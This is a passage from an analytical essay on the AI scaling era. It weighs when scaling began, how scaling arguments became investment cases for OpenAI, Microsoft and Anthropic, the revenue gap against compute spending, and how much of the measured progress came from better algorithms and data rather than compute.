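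This memory also has to be reconciled with the memo. Amodei had already argued there that little besides compute and data mattered, so he can't have first met the idea in 2019. But he says the memo covered AI in general rather than language models in particular, at a time when OpenAI was also working on robotics and video games. He may have held a general conjecture in 2017 or 2018 and seen convincing signs of it in language only with GPT-2. OpenAI mentioned room for improvement when it announced GPT-1 and predicted further gains from more compute and data when it announced GPT-2, which fits this account.

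In 2019 OpenAI had not yet settled on language models as its focus. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's largest training run that year was for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, and that it used about 35 times as much compute as GPT-2's. This supports the idea that OpenAI already had a scaling strategy, but it weakens the claim that GPT-2 was at the centre of it.

The best argument for 2019 is that all four kinds of evidence appeared together for the first time. Radford and colleagues compared four model sizes, OpenAI publicly predicted that larger models would do better, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July, and training records began to rise again in September. In 2017 and 2018 there were results and some belief in scaling, but no comparable investment. Most of the 2019 evidence came after GPT-2's release, so the year is easier to defend as the starting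 point than GPT-2 itself.

No particular year stands out in the cost of training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs would have risen 14-fold by 2019 and almost 200-fold by 2022. One would expect such steady growth if developers' willingness to spend had increased gradually rather than suddenly.

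Patel describes it in much the same way. When the hosts of Bankless asked him when the era began, he described a decade of growing compute, starting in 2012. When they later asked when researchers had realised that scaling would work, he called it "a slow process of more and more people appreciating" the role of compute. He didn't single out 2019 in either answer, despite the title of his book.

Amodei's estimate also counts somewhat against 2019 as the start of the scaling era. If one of the strongest advocates of scaling gave it a 50 percent chance and thought others gave it less, few developers can have made it their main strategy. A company can sensibly bet on even odds when the possible payoff is large enough, and OpenAI may have done so in 2019, but the rest of the field did not.

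Sutskever's choice of 2020 is better supported. From January, developers could use Kaplan's scaling laws to calculate how much better a larger model would be, and in May GPT-3 showed that the improvement continued at more than 100 times GPT-2's size. These results made scaling a plan that other companies could copy. But OpenAI must have decided to do this work before 2020. The better date is therefore 2019, and 2018 is possible, if the era starts when the first developer adopted the strategy, but 2020 is better if it starts when the field had good reason to follow.

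### From one company to an industry

Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that few laboratories believed in the hypothesis and that an arms race was unlikely. In 2022 he recalled that the GPT-3 paper had appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that critics had thought it absurd to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains in benchmark scores. Half a year later the paper had won a best paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along.

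Branwen advocated scaling, so his description of the critics may be unfair. But if researchers could revise their memories of GPT-3 within six months, as he describes, then recollections of 2019 in interviews from the mid-2020s deserve less weight than papers and announcements from the time.

Laboratories' actions in 2019 also differed from their stated beliefs. Between June 2019 and February 2020, researchers at Google, Facebook, Nvidia and Microsoft all published language models that used more compute than GPT-2, by Epoch AI's estimates. Meena used the most, nearly 60 times as much as GPT-2. These researchers clearly thought larger models were worth building, but they didn't have to believe the strong form of the hypothesis, since a company could train a large model just to get a better chatbot or search engine.

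The forecast that there would be no arms race held for a little over a year. In Epoch AI's list, no model used more training compute than GPT-3 until August 2021, when the Israeli company AI21 Labs published Jurassic-1-Jumbo. By the end of that year seven models had passed GPT-3, and their developers included Google, DeepMind, Microsoft with Nvidia, and the Chinese companies Baidu and Inspur.

As late as 2022, Branwen described scaling as "still a minority paradigm" and wrote that most deep learning researchers had no interest in it. He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the companies rushed to compete with it.

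Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as Google's PaLM from April 2022, so ChatGPT did not mark a jump in compute. Large companies did, however, become more willing to reorganise around language models. Branwen compares the launch to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. He writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and had DeepMind build a competitor. 2022 is therefore a good date for the start of the race between companies, but OpenAI had by then been following the scaling strategy for at least three years.

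Branwen's forecast about an arms race then turned out to be wrong. By July 2025, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok 4, which used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

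## How the hypothesis became a case for investment

Companies don't spend $10 billion a quarter just to see where a loss curve goes. They and their investors expect to earn the money back, and the reasoning that leads from the scaling hypothesis to that expectation has four steps:

1. More compute brings a predictable fall in loss.
2. Lower loss makes models more capable.
3. More capable models bring in more revenue.
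4. The revenue, or the prospect of it, pays for the next increase in compute.

The first two steps are the loss claim and the capability claim. Scaling laws support the loss claim directly, and benchmark scores support the capability claim on average. Neither covers prices, customers or competitors, so the steps that involve revenue need separate evidence.

### What a tenfold increase has to earn

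On the curve fitted to GPT-3, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth. Suppose that a developer's revenue R depends on loss through a power law, R ∝ L^(−k). Since L ∝ C^(−0.048),

R ∝ C^(0.048k)

Revenue keeps pace with compute only if 0.048k is at least 1, so k must be at least about 21. Each 1 percent cut in loss then has to raise revenue by about 23 percent. If ten times the compute costs only five times as much, k can be as low as about 15, and each 1 percent cut has to raise revenue by about 16 percent. The value of k depends on what customers will pay, so it can't be derived from a scaling law.

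Such a steep rise is possible. In a job of ten steps, as in an answer of ten tokens, a model with 90 percent accuracy per step usually fails and one with 99 percent usually succeeds. A business might pay nothing for the first model and a good part of a salary for the second. But by the same reasoning, several tenfold increases in compute could earn almost nothing, and an investor can't tell from the loss curve at what scale models will become valuable.

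The loss forecast was also a long extrapolation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that the trends would continue for models costing up to $10 billion. That upper limit is a million times the cost of the most expensive models they measured.

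In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said pretraining appealed to companies because it was a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". They knew that more compute and data would produce a better model, whereas money spent on researchers with new ideas might produce nothing. But pretraining reduces only the technical risk, since a model can reach its target loss and still find no paying customers.

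Amodei illustrated the last step to Patel with invented round numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the successor, so it loses $7 billion. Each model is profitable but doesn't earn enough to fund the next one. As long as training costs grow this fast, the company needs outside investors who believe in the next model before it exists.

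### OpenAI's case for billions

OpenAI's founders feared a rival before they had any theory of scale. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Musk later sued the company, and the case has made many of its early emails public.

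In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers lacked key ideas and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". Sixteen months later he had changed his mind, and in emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. In July 2017 he asked for OpenAI's graphics processors to increase from 600 to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them over the next year. He also wrote that there was "reason to believe" that less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI.

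In 2017 he observed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, so faster hardware widened the range of ideas that researchers could test. He listed several ideas that were still missing and expected people to find them once they had the machines. This reasoning had little to do with falling loss. It is closer to Branwen's weak form of the hypothesis than to the strong one, and his main example was the video game Dota 2, not language. Some of his forecasts in the same email failed badly, including that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would have solved the problem of adversarial examples by the end of the following month. Buying compute because of this email would still have been a good investment, though the reasons for doing so were partly wrong.

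OpenAI now says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. It wrote that account during the lawsuit, in which it wants to show that Musk agreed to a for-profit company. Sutskever's email also put the total hardware bill at under $10 billion. But the emails confirm that, well before GPT-2, OpenAI expected its spending to grow exponentially. Musk left the board in February 2018 and told OpenAI that December to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

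On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It said its own research had shown that the most impressive results needed the largest amounts of computing as well as new algorithms. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It planned no commercial products and hoped to create safe AGI first, then work out how to make a return.

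### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft had already turned OpenAI down once. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that in 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers for its Dota project and that a Microsoft cloud executive, Jason Zander, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter". TechCentral.ie reports that in January 2018 Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He also worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and criticise Microsoft on the way out.

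By June 2019 Scott wanted to invest, and he explained why in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that became public through the US antitrust case against Google. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), he admitted that he had dismissed the AI laboratories' game-playing projects as stunts. He took the laboratories more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, even though Google had shown how to build it. Google meanwhile had time to put such models into its products. A measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and Scott found Gmail's auto-complete "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

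Scott was motivated by fear of Google because it could train bigger models and was already using them to improve its products. His email is evidence for the step from capability to revenue, since one of those products was a search engine that already made a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft had accepted the scaling hypothesis, because the court blacked out most of the email and the legible parts mention neither GPT-2 nor any forecast of what a larger model would do.

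Nadella later testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches. He said this after ChatGPT's success, so the email is better evidence of his thinking in 2019. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, observed that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agreement made Azure OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so Microsoft could expect much of its investment to come back as sales.

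When OpenAI announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019, it said that its research required "a lot of capital for computational power" (OpenAI, 2019). Laboratories inside large companies often had their own clouds and didn't have to pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI said that building a product would have been the most obvious way to cover its costs but would have changed its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. That October, Vanian (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that even $1 billion was "petty cash" beside what OpenAI would need.

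Revenue became part of the argument only later. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, Altman told employees they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Microsoft was already preparing that investment in April, seven months before ChatGPT. In an email that month, which Musk's lawyer read out at the trial in 2026, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. According to GeekWire, a memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

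### Venture capital and Anthropic's pitch

Microsoft supplied 85 percent of the money that OpenAI's investors had put in by mid-2019, leaving less than $200 million from everyone else. Vinod Khosla's venture firm contributed $50 million of that for 5 percent of the company. Khosla said in 2023 that this was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years and that OpenAI's unusual governance made it "almost impossible to diligence". *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023) reports that he invested because he was convinced AI would transform everything. In *OpenAI’s original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026), he adds that Google and Baidu were racing ahead and that he didn't want Chinese AI to dominate the West. He also sent his investors a letter of apology, admitting how "foolhardy" the deal looked. Khosla seems to have bet on AI in general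 and against OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI had no product to assess, and he doesn't cite a scaling result in either account.

Thrive Capital waited to invest in OpenAI until it could see customers. Vince Hankes, who led its investment, says in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Thrive Capital’s Vince Hankes is betting big on OpenAI* that his firm found that other start-ups it was looking at were running on GPT-3. Thrive first invested in 2023 and led a round in October 2024 that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. By then OpenAI had 11 million paying ChatGPT customers, who accounted for 75 percent of its revenue. If most of them paid the standard $20 a month, subscriptions brought in about $2.6 billion a year and total revenue was about $3.5 billion, so the round valued OpenAI at around 45 times its annual revenue. Hankes also relied on scale, because he expected only a few companies to be able to afford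 the best models and thought that ChatGPT's subscriptions would help pay for OpenAI's.

Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which the news site TechCrunch obtained, relied much more on scale. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion in 18 months on a model 10 times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. Anthropic estimated that training would take on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.5. On GPT-3's curve, four times the compute lowers the loss by 6 percent. The phrase "10 times more capable" is hard to interpret, because no scaling law measures capability in units that allow such a comparison.

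The boldest claim in Anthropic's pitch was that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" (quoted in AIwire, 2023). Anthropic was using the fear of a rival's lead to attract investors. Scaling laws don't support the claim, since a latecomer with the same method, data and compute should reach the same loss. A permanent lead would require another advantage, such as models that speed up research on their successors or profits that let the leader buy far more chips than anyone else.

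In 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, latecomers can match last year's best model for a quarter of the price. But he also said that spending on the best models rises about tenfold a year, which would keep latecomers behind. Khosla now expects the best model to come from a different company about every six months. So far the market fits his expectation better than the pitch, but the real test will be the generations of models after 2026.

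### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the full argument together in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year. He also counted gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work for longer. He argued that similar growth had produced the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, so another jump of that size could bring AGI by 2027.

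His argument for investment started from there. He expected a single training cluster to cost more than $1 trillion by 2030 and to need 100 gigawatts of power, over a fifth of US electricity production. He thought AI revenue would grow fast enough that companies would be willing to build it, and suggested that one of the largest technology companies could reach $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. He also urged the United States to get there before China. His case draws on scale, products and fear of a rival, but it relies mostly on scale, because he inferred future revenue largely from future capability.

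Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. It had more than $1.5 billion in 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and mainly bought shares in companies that stood to gain from AI, including chipmakers and suppliers of data centres and power. These companies profit when AI developers spend, even if the developers never earn the money back. The fund's returns are therefore a test of his forecast about spending and only indirectly of his forecast about AGI.

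### The revenue gap

The best-known objection, from David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, concerns only revenue. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), he started with the $150 billion a year that he expected Nvidia's data-centre sales to reach by the end of 2024. Chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, so he doubled this to $300 billion. He doubled it again to allow the companies that rent or use the chips a gross margin of 50 percent. AI would have to bring in $600 billion to pay for one year's chips. Even with generous guesses about the large technology companies' AI revenue, he found a shortfall of $500 billion.

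Spending has grown since then. In February 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) listed planned capital spending for the year of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had raised its figure to about $220 billion and Alphabet to as much as $205 billion. With Meta's figure unchanged, the three plans total $560 billion. Capital spending already includes the buildings, so only Cahn's second doubling applies, and the companies would need about $1.1 trillion in sales to justify one year's investment. This overstates the gap somewhat, because some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and because chips bought in 2026 will earn revenue for several years.

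Anthropic's figures, though unaudited, are better evidence about whether revenue can catch up with spending. Amodei told Patel that revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's figures for the company's spending on compute and infrastructure, with the third quarter of 2026 converted to an annual rate.

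| | 2023 | Mid-2026, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up to $0.1 billion | $65 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $0.43 billion | About $40 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew about 650-fold over three years while its spending on compute grew about 90-fold. The investment argument requires revenue to outgrow compute spending in this way. In 2023 the company spent at least four times as much on compute as it took in. By the summer of 2026 it took in more than it spent on compute, though it also had salaries and other costs. The figures don't show how much of the growth came from scale, since Anthropic also changed its training methods and built a popular coding tool. They also don't refute Cahn, whose argument was about the whole industry, because one successful company may be taking customers from others.

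Investors have funded further growth. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. OpenAI reported a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors agreed to or discussed these valuations, which could fall quickly.

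### The danger of buying too early

A company that is sure about the technology can still be ruined if it misjudges when the revenue will arrive. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company must commit to them long before it knows its revenue. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that he was confident of reaching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, but that the trillions in revenue might take another one to five years. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could then afford to reserve $1 trillion of compute a year.

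| Revenue growth | Annual rate, end of 2026 | Annual rate, end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that if a company bought compute for continued tenfold growth and its revenue reached only $800 billion, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore bought enough for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for tenfold growth, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. He thought some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet". Anthropic had an interest in making its lower spending look prudent, but the same risk applies to anyone who buys compute in advance with borrowed money or long contracts.

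He had also guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but if the Reuters figure is right, it sped up. Seven months of growth at tenfold a year would have taken revenue from $10 billion to $38 billion, not the $65 billion Reuters reported. His caution probably lost the company sales, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a company can survive lost sales more easily than a bill it can't pay.

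The flat loss curve is another reason for restraint. In another invented example, Amodei considered a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. Raising the share to 70 percent would cost $20 billion and give 1.4 times as much training compute, which would lower the loss by 1.6 percent on GPT-3's curve. He thought the company might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

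Power and chips limit spending too. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion annually. It would also use about 60 percent as much electricity as American power stations produce, which averages about 500 gigawatts. He was doing the sums in his head, so they are best read as a rough sign of how soon growth must slow. He told Patel that one reason Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute for 2027 was that nobody could produce it. In the longer run he expects the size of the economy to set the limit, because compute is tripling each year and he thinks the economy might grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year even with powerful AI.

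### Bets on other methods

Some investors have also backed people who think scaling today's methods isn't enough. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning from experience. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised about $1 billion in 2026, according to press reports. These are large sums for companies with no revenue, but the three together have raised less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026.

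That ratio doesn't measure the odds in favour of scaling. A company that trains ever larger models needs far more money than one looking for a new idea, so it will raise more even if investors think both are equally likely to succeed. An investor can also fund both and expect one to fail.

An investor can also seriously doubt the scaling hypothesis and still invest a large sum, because a large enough possible return makes up for a low chance of success. OpenAI LP capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so Khosla's $50 million could have become at most $5 billion. If the only possible outcomes were reaching the cap and losing everything, he needed just a 1 percent chance of success to break even on average. The same calculation gives 14 percent for Microsoft's projected return of $92 billion on $13 billion, without counting any sales of cloud services or any protection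 against Google.

Rising valuations give the scaling hypothesis less support than they seem to. TechCentral.ie puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at $228 billion, about 17 times what it invested. That figure depends on what later investors were willing to pay, and many of them were relying on the same hypothesis. The growth in compute isn't independent evidence either, because investors funded it. Customers' spending is a better test of whether the models are useful, but customers will pay for a useful model whether or not scale is what improved it.

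## How much progress came from better algorithms

Sales figures can't separate the contribution of scale from that of better methods, but comparisons of training runs can. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result. A method may help large training runs more than small ones, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function. The gain from method A to method A′ is the function f for which

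A with C FLOP performs as well as A′ with C/f(C) FLOP

at every budget C. If f(C) is always 4, the saving is the same for small and large training runs. If f(C) rises from 4 to 400 as C grows, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and its gain means little unless one also knows the budget. The function can also be undefined. If the old method levels off at a poor result, no amount of compute lets it catch up with the new one.

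Researchers estimate f either by experiment or from published models. In an experiment, they train models with and without a change and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. This isolates the effect of the change, but few researchers can afford to do it with large models. Published models include large ones, but they differ in many ways at once, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

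### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image-recognition networks until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The reduction came partly from fewer passes through the training images and partly from fewer operations per image. The gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training it after 62 passes.

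For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied on the published record. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three old test sets, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They then adapted Chinchilla's formula so that a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it really has:

L = A/(N·e^(a(Y−Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y−Y₀)))^β

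Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which developers learned to use parameters and data more efficiently. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from algorithms at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 62 percent of the combined increase and algorithms for 38 percent. Ho and colleagues also conclude that compute contributed more. Their estimate excludes everything developers do after pretraining.

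### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might release the leading model without using much data, which would make extra data look less useful in the published record than it is.

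Underestimating how much extra data reduces the loss inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose better methods cut the loss by 5 percent in a year, ignoring the loss floor. Ho and colleagues put the exponent for data at around 0.04, so a developer would need 3.6 times as much data to achieve the same cut. The corrected Chinchilla fit has an exponent of about 0.37, so the developer would need only 1.15 times as much. On a log scale, the second estimate implies a yearly growth rate about nine times lower.

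Whitfill suggests on this basis that the published growth rate may be about nine times too high. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the total gain would shrink from 22,000-fold to about threefold, because the exponent would be divided by nine. A total that small is hard to believe, since the transformer alone cut compute at least sixfold on a translation test. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in exponents to the scale of the models in their data.

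The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the formula attributes to data some of the progress that came from methods. In one of Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year, but the formula's estimates ranged from 16.5 to 93 percent depending on how strongly data and methods were correlated. He recommends experiments in which the researcher decides who gets which method.

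### Testing the improvements one by one

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Simpler normalisation step, placed before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts its step size for each parameter | 1.67 |
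| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation in the feed-forward step | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overlap. When the researchers reversed four changes made since the original transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55 times, but they measured only 1.33 times. An old component can do badly mainly because it doesn't fit the newer ones around it. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may do worse than it did in a Model T.

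They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of recurrent network before 2017, and found a 7.9-fold total gain. Multiplying this by other studies' estimates for better data (3), a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network (2), and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a gain of about 76-fold. The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is still about 290 times larger.

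### Gains that grow with compute

The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 nats, they fitted these power laws:

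Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Transformer with older components: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage keeps growing as compute increases. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The gain therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The measurements fit this pattern, with the transformer needing 7.9 times less compute at a loss of 3.4 nats above the floor and 29 times less at 2.5 nats above it. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch to the transformer.

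The two transformers have almost the same exponent, which suggests that most improvements since 2017 help equally at every scale. The difference of 0.004 would add about 11 percent to the gain for each tenfold increase in compute.

Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data also helps large models more. Gundlach and colleagues calculate its gain by assuming that Chinchilla's published formula is correct and that developers had previously followed Kaplan's advice exactly. Their equation gives these values:

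| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

They combined these results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Improvement | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
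| Everything that helps equally at all scales | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of the total. The figure of 2.6 combines the measured 1.33 with the estimate of 2 for mixtures of experts. The figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total of 3,360, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements might explain the difference. The difference may be larger, because the totals don't quite match the annual rates. The paper gives growth factors of 2.1 a year for its own estimate and 2.83 for Ho and colleagues'. Over 11 years, these compound to about 3,500 and 93,000.

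The largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured, and the curves still pass through the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings could make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gain. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they give only a rough idea of how large it became.

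### Why the credit is hard to divide

Most estimates of how much scale and methods contributed assume that their effects multiply. But when the benefit of a better method depends on scale, the estimate depends on which change is counted first. For example, a developer can get from a small LSTM to the same large transformer in two ways. If the developer switches to a transformer first, the switch cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 8, and most of the later improvement seems to come from compute. If the developer enlarges the LSTM first, the switch cuts the compute needed by a factor of several hundred.

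Measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute every year. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Someone who uses an old baseline can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years when no one invents a better algorithm.

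Mixtures of experts may be scale-dependent too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it keeps growing with compute. If they are right, the share of progress that depends on scale is larger than 88 percent.

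Part of the gain depended on both the transformer and heavy spending. Supporters of scaling can correctly say that the transformer was worth little until developers spent heavily on it, and critics can correctly answer that most of the money would have been wasted on LSTMs. Neither point is a reason to credit that part of the gain to algorithms or scale alone.

### Better data and the cost of matching GPT-2

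Estimates of algorithmic progress often include improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that data accounts for most of the measured gain, although he sees signs that new architectures and training algorithms have started to matter more. Patel and a co-author tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

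The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text was OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. From a starting point of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain and the 2025 data alone gave a 12.0-fold gain. Using both gave about a 15-fold gain, calculated from the reported rate of 1.57-fold a year. This is well below the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains.

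The experiment lets us estimate how much less it now costs to match a small model built like GPT-2. Suppose that training the model took $1,000 of computing in 2019, and that the price of computing has halved every two years, the usual rate for Moore's law. After six years, the same amount of computing would cost an eighth as much.

| Changes since 2019 | Cost of the same benchmark score |
|---|---|
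| None | $1,000 |
| 2025 recipe only | $270 |
| 2025 data only | $83 |
| 2025 recipe and data | $67 |
| 2025 recipe, data and hardware | $8 |

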